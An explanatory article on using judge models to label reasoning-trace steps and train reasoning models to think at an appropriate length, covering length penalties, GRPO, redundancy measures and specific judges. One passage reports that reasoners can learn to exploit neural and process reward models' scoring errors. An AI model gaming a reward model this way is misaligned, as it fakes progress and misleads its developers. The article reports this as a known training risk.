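# Using a judge model to label reasoning steps and train a reasoning model to think at an appropriate length

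## Why would a reasoning model need a judge of its steps?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives an answer. It often keeps writing long after it has reached the right result, which uses extra computing time and keeps the user waiting. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to cut this excess with a second language model, the judge, which reads the reasoning and labels which parts were needed to reach the answer. The groups then use these labels to train the first model, the reasoner.

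### Reasoning models and the answer checker

*Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, divides a reasoning model's output into a series of reasoning units and a final answer. The full text of the reasoning is called the trace, and its segments are called steps.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the best-documented way to produce a reasoning model. The method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For mathematics, the program uses fixed rules to compare the final answer with a known reference answer. For code, a compiler and test cases check the answer. DeepSeek added a reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning and the answer between the proper tags, and placed no constraint on the reasoning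 itself.

Over 10,400 training steps, the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its accuracy on the 2024 AIME (an American mathematics competition for school students) from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, although length was not part of the reward. The later DeepSeek-R1 combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example traces. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this combination as the dominant recipe.

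### Why the reward puts no limit on length

An answer checker gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer after 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gets the same reward as one after 6,000. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) base a theorem on this fact.

In the theorem's model of reasoning, each problem has a difficulty K, the number of successful advances that a correct answer requires. At each step the reasoner tries to advance, idles (by restating or rechecking, for example), or stops and answers. Each attempt to advance succeeds independently with probability p < 1, and progress is never lost. The reward is 1 if at least K attempts have succeeded when the reasoner stops, and 0 otherwise. There is no cap on length and no penalty for it. Under these conditions, according to the theorem, no policy with a finite expected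 stopping time is optimal.

Suppose a problem takes K = 3 advances to solve, and each attempt has a p = 1/2 chance of making one. A reasoner that always stops after 6 attempts has a 66% chance of having made all three advances. The chance rises to about 95% after 10 attempts and 99.98% after 20. It never reaches 100%, so stopping later always gives a higher expected reward.

The proof depends on an assumption that Zhai and colleagues do not state, that the reasoner decides when to stop without knowing which attempts have succeeded. A reasoner that could recognise its third success would stop there, after K/p = 6 attempts on average, and earn the full reward every time, so its policy would be both finite and optimal. The always-successful policy that the proof constructs for comparison also needs this knowledge, because it continues until it has K successes. The theorem therefore holds only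 for a reasoner that cannot tell whether it has finished.

Real reasoning models presumably fall somewhere in between, with partial information about whether their answer is right. A weaker conclusion still holds for them. Another check can raise the expected reward while the model has doubts and doesn't lower it once the doubts are gone, so the reward doesn't favour stopping in either case.

In practice, a hard cap stops traces from growing indefinitely. DeepSeek limited each rollout, a complete output sampled during training, to 32,768 tokens. When it raised the cap to 65,536 after 8,200 training steps, both accuracy and response length jumped. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on learning step rewards, explains that caps hold back growth in length because a rollout that exceeds the limit almost always gets zero reward.

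In *SCOPE-RL*, Baidu researchers Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a reward based only on the final answer. Its average output grew from 5,727 tokens to 6,936 with one set of training problems and to 8,228 with another. Average accuracy on four benchmarks also rose, from 40.5% to 55.8% with the first set and 53.6% with the second, so the added length should not all be counted as waste.

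Some of this reasoning is surely waste. DeepSeek's researchers concede that R1 still overthinks simple questions, continuing to reason with no benefit. Yue and colleagues give "What is 2 + 3?" as an example of a query that triggers a full chain of reasoning. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, sampled many correct responses to the same question and found that the longest were two to three times as long as the shortest. Zhai and colleagues tested how early a model could have stopped and still answered correctly, and put the share of redundant steps above 60% in every condition.

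### The plain length penalty, worked through

The obvious fix is to penalize length. *DLER* (2025) gives the general form as the correctness reward plus a length term, which either lowers the reward as the output grows or sets it to zero past a limit. Among the variants Gao and colleagues list, Kimi k1.5 subtracts an amount that depends only on length, L1 also accounts for the question's difficulty, and ThinkPrune lowers the limit in stages.

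What such a penalty teaches depends on how training turns rewards into updates. Most of this work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The reasoner writes a group of rollouts for one problem, and each rollout gets an advantage, a score relative to the rest of its group:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

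Here r_i is the reward of rollout i. A positive advantage makes that rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

If four correct rollouts are 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 6,000 tokens long, and the reward is 1 minus 0.0001 per token, their rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. The mean reward is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.187.

| Length of rollout | Reward, answer check only | Advantage | Reward with length penalty | Advantage |
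|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +1.07 |
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | +0.53 |
| 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 6,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.60 |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts, as in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026). Dividing by one less than that number would shrink all the figures by the same factor, and the last would become −1.39.

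With the answer check alone, all four rewards are equal and the group has no effect on the model. (The formula would divide zero by zero, and implementations set the advantage to zero.) With the penalty, the four rewards differ only because of length, so length determines the whole update. Even a penalty of 0.000001 per token would give practically the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the differences between rewards. On problems that the reasoner always solves, a tiny penalty therefore pushes towards shorter output about as strongly as a large one.

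The size of the length penalty matters on hard problems. If a correct answer earns 1 and each token subtracts 0.0001, a correct answer that took 12,000 tokens scores −0.2. If wrong answers score zero, comparing answers within a group then trains the reasoner to favor wrong answers over long correct ones.

Adjusting the coefficient also cannot make a length penalty distinguish useful steps from unnecessary ones. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) proves that when the only reward comes at the end of a rollout, every token in that rollout receives the same advantage. This still holds after subtracting a penalty for total length, because the result is one number for the whole output. In the example, all 6,000 tokens of the longest rollout get −1.60, including the lines that derive the correct answer, and all 1,000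 tokens of the shortest get +1.07, including any that merely restate the question. The longest rollout may have used its tokens on cases the problem required, and the shortest may have skipped those cases and reached the correct answer by luck, but the penalty would be the same either way.

Some of this averages out over many groups, because a habit that lengthens traces without improving answers will appear more often in lower-reward rollouts. This is presumably why length penalties work. But it is an indirect way to learn which steps were unnecessary, given that the evidence is written in the trace.

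### The training loop with a judge

Besides length penalties and budgets that depend on difficulty, Zhai and colleagues suggest rewarding the reasoning model for each verified step of progress, which would remove the incentive to add steps that make none. The answer checker compares only the final answer, so a judge model has to identify which steps make progress.

Its job can be quite narrow. For *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do one thing, which was to find the place in a trace where the correct answer first appears. The judge of Liu and colleagues has a broader task and assigns every step to a category, such as useful or redundant. Their method also shows the whole loop in its usual order:

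1. The reasoner samples a group of rollouts for a training problem, eight in their experiments.
2. The answer checker compares each final answer with the reference answer. A wrong answer gets zero, however tidy its reasoning. This rule is the correctness gate.
3. The judge reads each correct rollout, divides its trace into steps and labels them.
4. A fixed formula turns the labels into a reward.
5. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and updates the reasoner, which then moves on to new problems.

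The judge itself does not learn during this process. Its weights, its instructions and the reward formula all stay fixed while the reasoner changes.

Suppose that, in the four rollouts from the table, the judge labels as necessary for the answer half the steps at 1,000 tokens, 60% at 2,000, 80% at 3,000 and 90% at 6,000. If the reward is that share, the advantages are −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26, the reverse of the order under the length penalty. This is an extreme case, and such a reward would let traces grow without limit as long as the judge labeled each step necessary, so Liu and colleagues multiply in a mild discount for the number of steps.

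A judge does not automatically solve the problem of uniform credit. In the example, as in the method of Liu and colleagues, the labels are combined into one reward per rollout, which GRPO applies to every token. Training favours traces with a better mix of steps, but within a trace, a redundant step gets the same credit as a useful one. To credit steps differently, the update has to apply each label to the step it describes. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, includes a variant that does this. It rewards each step separately and gives every token the sum of the normalised rewards of the steps that end at or after it.

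### How a judge differs from a process reward model

That variant took its step rewards from a process reward model, which is trained to score individual reasoning steps, usually for correctness. Step supervision predates today's reasoning models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models by having each choose the best of 500 sampled solutions. It found that models trained on step-level labels beat those trained on outcomes at every amount of data. *DeepSeekMath* then reported a similar advantage from using step rewards to train the reasoner itself.

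A step can be correct without being needed, however. The process reward model in *ScalePRM* (2025) marks each step correct or incorrect and gives a final verdict on the solution. A trace might add the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them, get 5,050, and then add them again by another route and get the same answer. Every step is correct, so a process reward model would have no errors to mark. A judge of need would mark the second calculation as unnecessary, or at least have to decide whether one check is worth having.

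Rewarding correct steps may even make traces longer. *Cliff* reports that its method, which builds step rewards around the first mistake in a rollout, encourages lengthening more than ordinary GRPO does. The judge that Liu and colleagues use is not entirely distinct from a learned process reward model, since one of its categories is for errors. But it never decides whether the final answer is right, which is close to what a process reward model is often used for.

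This restriction also partly answers an old objection to neural reward models, which is that models learn to exploit them. DeepSeek saw this happen during large-scale reinforcement learning, so it kept neural reward models out of its reasoning training, whether they scored outcomes or steps. *VeriGate* (2026) raises the same concern about process reward models: a reasoner trained directly on their scores can learn to exploit systematic scoring errors without reasoning any better. Using a judge brings a neural network back into the reward. The correctness gate prevents the judge from rewarding a wrong answer, but the judge can still give too much reward to a right answer whose steps only look necessary.

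## Which reasoning steps are unnecessary, and how long is long enough?

A judge cannot mark the unnecessary steps in a trace until someone has defined what makes a step necessary. Researchers use four main standards, which can give very different results for the same text. Suppose a reasoner has to say how many whole numbers from 1 to 30 are divisible by 2 or by 3, and writes six steps:

1. There are 15 multiples of 2.
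2. There are 10 multiples of 3.
3. That makes 25.
4. But this total includes the multiples of 6 twice.
5. There are 5 multiples of 6, so the answer is 15 + 10 − 5 = 20.
6. As a check, 10 of the numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 3, and 30 − 10 = 20.

| Standard | What is redundant | Redundant steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Everything after the correct answer first appears | Step 6 |
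| Truncation | Everything after the earliest point at which the model, forced to answer, gets it right | Steps 2 to 6 for a model that can do the rest unaided, only step 6 for one that cannot |
| Role | Every step of a kind that the researchers regard as waste | Step 6 if only repeated work is waste, steps 3, 4 and 6 if errors and checks are too |
| Shortest path | Every step outside the shortest chain that establishes the answer | Steps 3, 4 and 6 |

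Depending on the standard, between one and five of the six steps are redundant. Published rates of overthinking vary widely for the same reason.

### Measured rates of redundancy

The first-answer standard is the simplest, and the training method LC-R1 relies on it. *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, which introduced LC-R1, defines the valid thinking rate as the share of thinking tokens up to the point where the correct answer first appears. Over five mathematics benchmarks, the rate averaged 57.5% for Qwen3-32B, 59.2% for QwQ-32B, 60.8% for a Nemotron model and 65.3% for DeepSeek-R1, so roughly 35% to 43% of the thinking came after that point.

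*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) reports a related figure. Across five models, 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens came after the model had reached its final answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

The truncation standard gives much higher rates. Zhai and colleagues cut each correct trace after its first step, after its second, and so on. At each cut they insert the marker that ends the model's thinking and make it fill in a final answer at once, with room for only 64 tokens. If the trace has N steps, and k* is the smallest number of steps after which the forced answer is correct, its redundancy is

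ρ = 1 − k*/N

If a model can answer correctly after 5 steps of a 50-step trace, the trace has a redundancy of 90%. The study covered 1,880 correct traces from four models on two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems). Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the median k* was one step.

Two of the models appear in both studies, so their rates on MATH-500 can be compared. The last row shows the results of repeating the truncation test with a separate model, GPT-4o mini, which had to work out the answer from the same partial trace.

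| Redundant share of the trace on MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After the first correct answer | 40% | 47% |
| After the first cut where the model itself answers correctly | 69% | 91% |
| After the first cut where GPT-4o mini answers correctly | 58% | 60% |

The first row counts tokens and the others count steps, but this makes little difference, because Zhai and colleagues got nearly the same rates when they counted words. The two studies also used different traces, and Zhai and colleagues sampled only 150 of the 500 problems. Even so, the 44-point gap for QwQ-32B is probably due mostly to the difference in standards.

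Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger truncation study, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They sampled 16 forced answers at every cut, to allow for chance, and looked for the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. Across 92,448 traces from six models on mathematics, science and programming problems, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that cut. The average per model ranged from 41% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

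Several features of the method push this figure up. Choosing the cut with the highest score favors lucky samples, and with only 4 answers per cut the rate would have been 74.7%. A trace that never yields a correct answer also counts as entirely redundant, because all its cuts tie at zero and the rule picks the earliest. The forced answers could also run to 4,096 tokens, and most of the problems came with instructions to reason step by step, so a model could keep reasoning in its answer after the cut without those tokens counting as thinking.

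*CoTJudger* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applies the shortest-path standard, with GPT-5 as the judge. GPT-5 divides a trace into steps, gives each one a role, identifies repeats and finds the steps that state an answer. The method then builds a graph in which each step links to the next. Extra links skip checks that confirmed earlier work, skip steps that proved wrong, and connect an abandoned approach to its replacement. A search lists the paths from the start to each correct answer, shortest first, and GPT-5 tests whether the steps on a path are enough to derive the answer. The first path to pass is the shortest effective path. If it contains L of the trace's V steps, the redundancy is (V − L)/V.

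On 896 problems in mathematics, science, programming and general reasoning, average redundancy ranged from 33% for Gemini-3-Pro to 87% for Qwen3-Max, with DeepSeek-R1 at 78%. Some of this spread may come from differences in step length, because the method counts whole steps and misses repetition within them. Gemini-3-Pro's steps averaged about 390 tokens and DeepSeek-R1's about 29. The results also depend heavily on GPT-5, which Li and colleagues acknowledge could bias them.

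Sorting steps by role gives a rate of unnecessary steps only once someone decides which roles are unnecessary. Liu and colleagues build this decision into their judge by including a category for redundant steps. Most of the categories in CoTJudger only describe what a step does, such as drawing an inference, verifying, correcting or repeating. Repetition and clarification made up 10% to 20% of steps in every subject area. Counting only these as unnecessary would give a much lower rate than the shortest-path figures suggest. The mix of roles also varies by subject. In programming, the largest category was working through test cases, at 28.5%, and few programmers would call all of that unnecessary.

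### Answering early without showing why

Zhai and colleagues describe a 141-step trace for a problem about seating people in a circle. The first step only sets up inclusion–exclusion, a counting method that corrects for overlaps, but when the model was forced to answer at that point, its answer was already correct. The other 140 steps count the arrangements, recount them in other ways and test a smaller case. These steps make up 99% of the trace, and all of them are redundant by the truncation standard.

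A step that only sets up the method does not contain the correct number, so the model must have got it another way. It may have done the rest of the calculation internally or remembered the answer to a published problem, and the test does not show which. The earliest cut comes after step 1, so the test also does not show whether that step was needed. Guan and colleagues included a cut before any thinking, and their six models still solved 69% of MATH-500 problems on average, compared with 13% of AIME problems. So on easier benchmarks, much of the redundancy that truncation finds probably comes from problems the model could have answered without thinking.

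Results with an outside reader support the same conclusion. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on MATH-500, redundancy was 91% when the model completed its own traces and 31% when GPT-4o mini completed them. Zhai and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 is good at reading its own style. It may also be better at mathematics than GPT-4o mini and so able to supply the missing steps.

This matters for a judge model because it is also an outside reader. It can apply the first-answer, role and shortest-path standards by reading the trace, but it can only estimate what the reasoning model could have answered from a partial trace. Measuring that requires running the reasoning model again from each point where the trace is cut.

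Steps after an early correct answer can still be useful, most obviously because they justify it. In the example at the start of this section, a model that answers "20" after step 1 is right, but it gives readers no way to check the answer. Zhai and colleagues measure whether the model still needs a step to reach the answer, and they treat whether the step was useless as a separate question.

Min and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate how well reasoning traces justified their answers, on a scale from 10 to 100. Full traces scored 51.8. Traces cut short by two methods that stop when the answer looks settled scored 46.5 and 46.7. Traces from a third method, which also waits for the reasoning to start repeating itself, scored 54.8. The differences are modest and come from a single judge model, but they suggest that a model can often answer before its written reasoning adequately justifies the answer.

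The reasoner also lacks the reference answer, which the researchers use to find the earliest sufficient cut. After step 1, its candidate answer may be right 70% of the time, and the later steps may raise that to 95%. Those steps look redundant in the traces where the candidate was already right, but the reasoner could not have identified those traces after step 1.

Zhai and colleagues also tried deleting one step at a time. On MATH-500, only 80 of 8,507 deletions (about 1%) turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This is weak evidence of how many steps could be removed together, because each shortened trace still contained everything else, usually including the answer. In the example, step 6 still gives 20 if step 5 is deleted. In a separate test of QwQ-32B, the last 5% of the trace was always enough to recover the answer.

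### Lucky guesses, useful checks and abandoned answers

Suppose the reasoner had opened with "probably 20" and then worked through the six steps. Read literally, the first-answer standard would label all six redundant, although nothing before them supports the guess. Truncation has a similar weakness because it accepts the first correct answer among many attempts. If a model guesses right one time in five and its guesses are independent, ten early cuts give an 89% chance of at least one correct answer. Guesses from the same trace are not independent, so the chance is lower, but the bias remains. The shortest-path standard handles this case best because GPT-5 has to confirm that the answer follows from the steps.

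That standard works less well when a check catches a mistake. In the example, step 4 exposes the error in step 3. CoTJudger's rules add a shortcut from step 2 to step 5, which leaves steps 3 and 4 off the shortest path. In hindsight, a writer who remembered the overlap would have needed neither step. But a model that makes the mistake and skips the check will answer 25, so a reward for short paths would count as waste a step that was needed to correct the mistake. The first-answer standard keeps step 4, but it also keeps every dead end before the correct answer. Role labels can do better if they distinguish checks that change something from checks that confirm what was already clear.

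How often checks help varies between models. Li and colleagues studied traces that continued after stating an answer. Distilled models, which learn from the traces of a larger model, often changed correct answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to correct ones. Gemini-3-Pro rarely did either. Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly kept confirming correct answers. A judge that treated all checks alike would be too harsh on some of these models or too lenient on others.

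A model that keeps reasoning after it reaches the correct answer can end on a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking, and call it verbose overthinking if the model still ends on the correct answer. They force the model to answer before the first step and after every step. The harmful rate is the share of all problems where at least one of these answers was correct but the final one was wrong.

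For Qwen3, the rate was 22% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 33% on the 2025 AIME. For InternS1, the rates were 20% and 33%. Models that read images showed the same pattern, with rates from 4% for one model on diagram questions to 23% for another on visual mathematics. One model correctly found an angle of 65°, then kept reasoning and changed it to 61° because of an arithmetic error. Such errors were rarely the main cause in the 4,842 harmful traces from image-reading models that a judge model examined. It attributed most of them to faulty logic and misread images.

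These rates probably overstate how often a model gives up an answer it had properly worked out. One correct forced answer is enough for a trace to count, and Qwen3's AIME traces averaged more than 370 steps, each with its own attempt. The 2025 AIME also has only 30 problems. Guan and colleagues averaged 16 answers at each cut and found that AIME accuracy fell by only 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points between the best cut and the end for their two Qwen3 models. Across all their models and benchmarks, accuracy fell by 9 points. The largest fall was 17 points on GPQA, where questions have four options and a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

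Caldarella and colleagues argue that chance is not the explanation. Among questions that a model got right at some point, harmful overthinking affected 24% of the free-form questions but only 11% of the multiple-choice ones, where lucky guesses should be more common. Their argument is reasonable, although the free-form questions may also have been harder.

In the training loop described earlier, the judge is never given traces with harmful overthinking, because a trace that abandons the right answer fails the answer check first. The resulting zero reward discourages such traces, but it applies equally to all their steps, including those that found the right answer.

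### Stopping too early

A model can also stop reasoning before its answer is reliable. *DyCon* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When the model skipped its thinking altogether, its accuracy fell from 92% to 80% on MATH-500 and from 50% to 17% on the 2024 AIME.

Stopping a model at a simple sign that it has finished can greatly reduce accuracy. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as two consecutive steps had the same last number. This removed 68% of the words but cut accuracy from 72.5% to 32.5%, because the model often restates an intermediate result before the final calculation. Min and colleagues tested a rule that stops once consecutive trial answers agree. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, average accuracy on five benchmarks dropped from 81.7% to 23.2%, and the model solved none of the AIME problems from 2024 or 2025. A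 model can evidently repeat the same wrong guess several times early in a problem.

Min and colleagues' own method waits longer before stopping the reasoning. A small model compares each step with the one before it, and the method checks whether the answer is stable and the reasoner is confident in it only when a step adds nothing new. Across five models, this saved 26% of the tokens with no loss in average accuracy. That is well below the 41% to 52% of tokens that the models wrote after reaching their final answers, so much of the apparent waste is hard to remove safely while the model is still running.

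Stopping early doesn't necessarily prevent harmful overthinking either. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the image-reading models after five unchanged answers, the average trace shrank from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but the rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4%. Some traces leave the right answer and later return to it, and the rule presumably stopped them before they returned.

### How the right length varies

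For a reasoner that cannot see the reference answer, a sensible place to stop is where further reasoning no longer raises its chance of being right. That point depends on the problem and on the model. Zhai and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500:

| Model | Steps needed, easiest level | Steps needed, hardest level | Redundant share, easiest level | Redundant share, hardest level |
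|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.6 | 19.0 | 72% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B | 1.1 | 16.0 | 95% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 4.5 | 32.3 | 73% | 46% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 1.0 | 30.5 | 94% | 83% |

The number of steps needed is the average k* from the truncation test, so the warnings about early answers apply here too. On the hardest problems, all four models needed far more steps, and a smaller share of each trace was redundant. The small distilled model needed 32 steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model it learned from, needed 19. So a length that is wasteful for one model may be too short for another.

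Li and colleagues found that open models' reasoning traces looped and backtracked most on the easiest and hardest problems, and were most direct when the difficulty matched the model's ability. The loops were mostly unnecessary on easy problems, but on very hard ones the models were struggling. These cases call for different treatment, since a struggling model may need a better approach more than a shorter trace.

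Difficulty also changes as the reasoning proceeds. Tu and colleagues asked models to rate, after each step of a hard problem, whether they had almost solved it, still had some doubt or were missing a key insight. The average rating moved toward "almost solved" over the trace, with some reversals. Tu and colleagues could also predict how much reasoning was left by applying a linear formula to the model's internal state. When the prediction was low, they made words such as "wait" less likely. This shortened the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's output by 16% to 39% on six mathematics benchmarks without lowering accuracy on any of them. However, the formula was trained on how much the model actually reasoned, including unnecessary steps, so it is an imperfect measure of how much reasoning the model needs.

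There is no single right length, even for one model and one problem. When Guan and colleagues sampled 16 traces per problem, the redundant share differed by 20 percentage points on average between two traces of the same problem. The model may find a good approach at once in one trace and follow a dead end for the first thousand tokens in another.

They also calculated how few thinking tokens would match the accuracy of full thinking if someone with the reference answers chose the stopping points. Choosing between full thinking and none for each problem would require up to 71% of the tokens. Setting a separate token limit for each problem would require 35%, and choosing a separate stopping point for each trace would require 14%. Real methods will not save as many tokens, because these choices use hindsight and benefit from lucky samples. But the gap between 35% and 14% is a reason to read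 each trace instead of setting a length for each problem. A judge can do that during training, when the reference answers are available.

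## How does a judge model turn a reasoning trace into labels?

Before a judge can label a trace, researchers have to decide how to split it into steps, what text to give the judge, what to ask about that text and what form the output should take. These decisions determine which kinds of waste the labels can capture and how much compute the labeling takes. Three judges from 2025 and 2026 cover most of the options.

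LC-R1, the method from *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, uses an extractor that copies out a trace up to the first correct answer. DECS, from *Overthinking Reduction with Decoupled Rewards and Curriculum Data Scheduling* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026), uses a detector that reads the trace one piece at a time and answers yes or no for each. In SCOPE-RL (Liu and colleagues), the judge gives every step one of five roles.

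| | LC-R1 extractor | DECS detector | SCOPE-RL judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned | Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | GPT-4.1-mini, prompted only |
| How the trace is cut | No cutting | At words such as "Wait" | By the judge itself |
| Input, besides the problem and reference answer | Whole trace | One chunk | Whole trace |
| Output | Copy of the trace up to the first correct answer | Yes or no | A role for each step |
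| Calls | One per rollout | One per chunk of a correct rollout | One per correct rollout |

### Cutting the trace into steps

A common rule is to split the trace into steps at blank lines. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, point out that models tend to leave blank lines around equations, so the sentence that introduces an equation becomes one step and the equation another. A judge has little to evaluate in a step that consists only of "Similarly, for the second term, we have". Xiong and colleagues also report that, for most open reasoning models, the rule produces more than 150 steps per trace, each about 30 tokens long.

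The researchers instead taught the reasoner to mark its own steps. First, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put tags around the steps in correct solutions. They instructed it to give each step one purpose, to make sure the lines in a step formed a continuous argument, and to start a new step when the work entered a new phase, such as checking the answer. They kept only the tagged versions that reproduced the original solution exactly, and fine-tuned the reasoner on them. The average number of steps per solution fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed. However, every new reasoner needs this extra round of fine-tuning.

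DECS needs no such preparation. A program starts a new chunk at the words "Wait", "But", "Alternatively", "Hmm", "However" and "Let", which often signal a change of direction. This takes almost no compute and records exactly which tokens belong to each chunk, so the training method can treat tokens in different chunks differently. But the split depends on the reasoner's wording. "Let" also opens ordinary definitions such as "Let x be the length", which only adds an extra chunk. A missing marker is a bigger problem, because text that follows the answer then stays in the answer's chunk.

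In SCOPE-RL, the judge splits the trace into steps. It can follow the meaning of the text, so it needs no word list. But a language model may tidy up the steps as it lists them, and so remove the waste it is supposed to label. Liu and colleagues guard against this in the prompts for a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which they use only to evaluate the reasoner. In one prompt, they ask the model only to split the trace, keeping repetitions, checks and hesitations as separate steps and never merging similar ones. They use another prompt to assign the roles afterward.

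How the judge divides the trace into steps affects the reward, because SCOPE-RL uses the share of steps in each role. If the judge splits one redundant passage into three steps, the passage counts three times.

### What the judge receives and what it has to answer

All three judges receive the problem and the reference answer, so they don't have to solve the problem themselves. This is presumably why such small models can label the traces. The answer checker already needs reference answers, so giving them to the judges requires no extra data, but it limits these judges to problems with known answers.

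To find where the correct answer first appears in a trace, DECS prompts the judge model to decide whether a chunk contains something that can serve as the final answer and that agrees in meaning with the reference answer. A plain text search for the reference answer can stop too early. For example, if the problem asks how many diagonals a pentagon has, the answer is 5, but a pentagon also has 5 corners, so a search would stop at "each of the 5 corners", before the reasoner had counted any diagonals. A search would also miss a correct answer written in another form, such as "one half" for 0.5.

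LC-R1 prompts the extractor to copy everything in the trace up to the end of the first sentence that reveals the reference answer. The prompt includes an example in which a trace works out 1 + 1, gets 2 and then checks the result, and the correct output leaves out the check.

The DECS detector receives one chunk without the rest of the trace. This keeps each input short, and the detector can process many chunks in parallel because the verdicts are independent. However, a single chunk doesn't show whether it repeats earlier work or whether an answer follows from what came before, so the detector can output "yes" for a lucky guess. The SCOPE-RL judge needs the whole trace, which can run to 16,384 tokens, because a step is redundant only in relation to earlier steps.

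### The output and the number of calls

Copying is an inefficient way to mark a position, because a language model has to generate the copy token by token. In one sample trace from *Optimizing Length Compression in Large Reasoning Models*, the correct answer first appears after 537 of the 1,239 thinking tokens. The extractor would have to write all 537 to mark that point, while a sentence number would take two or three. A small model could also make mistakes when copying a long trace. The advantage of copying is that LC-R1 trains on the shortened trace, so the output is ready to use. The extractor runs on every rollout, including those with wrong answers. If a trace never reaches the correct answer, the method keeps all of it.

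The DECS detector writes only a yes or no in a fixed format, but it needs one call per chunk, so a trace with 60 chunks takes 60 calls. Each call repeats the problem and the reference answer. Even so, when Jiang and colleagues timed five training steps, the detector took only 94 to 130 seconds of each 39- to 63-minute step, or 3% to 5% of the total time.

SCOPE-RL calls the judge, a commercial model, once for each correct rollout and receives the labels as a structured list. Each training step uses 48 problems with 8 rollouts each, so a step can require up to 384 calls. Skipping wrong rollouts saves the most calls on problems that the reasoner rarely solves.

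The judge could produce a shorter output by giving the whole trace a single score. Liu and colleagues tried this with the same judge and the same correctness gate. The resulting reasoner averaged 64.0% accuracy and 7,277 tokens, compared with 66.4% and 5,815 tokens when the judge labeled each step. The share of useful steps was almost the same in both versions, so labeling each step seems to have helped mainly by shortening the traces.

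### Training the two small judges

Both fine-tuned judges learned from a larger model's labels. For the LC-R1 extractor, researchers collected 5,000 examples from the MATH dataset of competition problems, each with a problem, a trace and a reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash located the first correct answer in each trace. The researchers filtered the results with fixed rules, then trained the 3-billion-parameter extractor on them for two full passes through the data.

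Jiang and colleagues took traces from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public collection of mathematical reasoning, and cut them into chunks at the marker words. Qwen2.5-72B then answered yes or no for each chunk. The necessary prefix is everything up to and including the first chunk that received a yes. They discarded answers in the wrong format and continued until they had labels for 5,000 different problems. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter detector for two epochs, with the same prompt that it uses after training.

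The detector reads ordinary text, so it works with any family of reasoners. A classifier trained to mark the boundary directly among the reasoner's tokens would avoid the separate calls, but it would have to split text into tokens the same way the reasoner does, so a new family of reasoners might need a new classifier.

The SCOPE-RL judge needs no training data, and researchers can change what counts as redundant by editing its prompt. Changing the definition for the other two judges would require new labels and another round of fine-tuning. But SCOPE-RL depends on an outside company's model during its second training stage, the only stage that uses the judge.

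### The five roles

Liu and colleagues give the fullest definitions in the prompt for their evaluation judge:

| Role | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Reversion | The reasoner needlessly doubts or revises a step that was correct, and the solution moves backwards |
| Error | The step contains a mathematical or logical mistake that the reasoner does not explicitly correct |
| Redundant | The step is correct but only restates something already established |
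| Mechanical | The step is correct and new but only carries out a routine operation, such as arithmetic or substitution |
| Useful | Anything else that advances the solution, such as choosing a strategy or dividing the problem into cases |

Some steps fit more than one definition, such as a needless doubt that contains a miscalculation. The prompt has the judge apply the roles in the order of the table, so this step would be labeled a reversion. Liu and colleagues state this order only for the evaluation judge, but the training judge also assigns each step one of the same five roles.

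A doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" is a reversion if the earlier step was right, but it can be useful if that step was wrong. With hindsight, the judge can therefore separate checks that fix mistakes from checks that only do harm, which the shortest-path standard cannot do.

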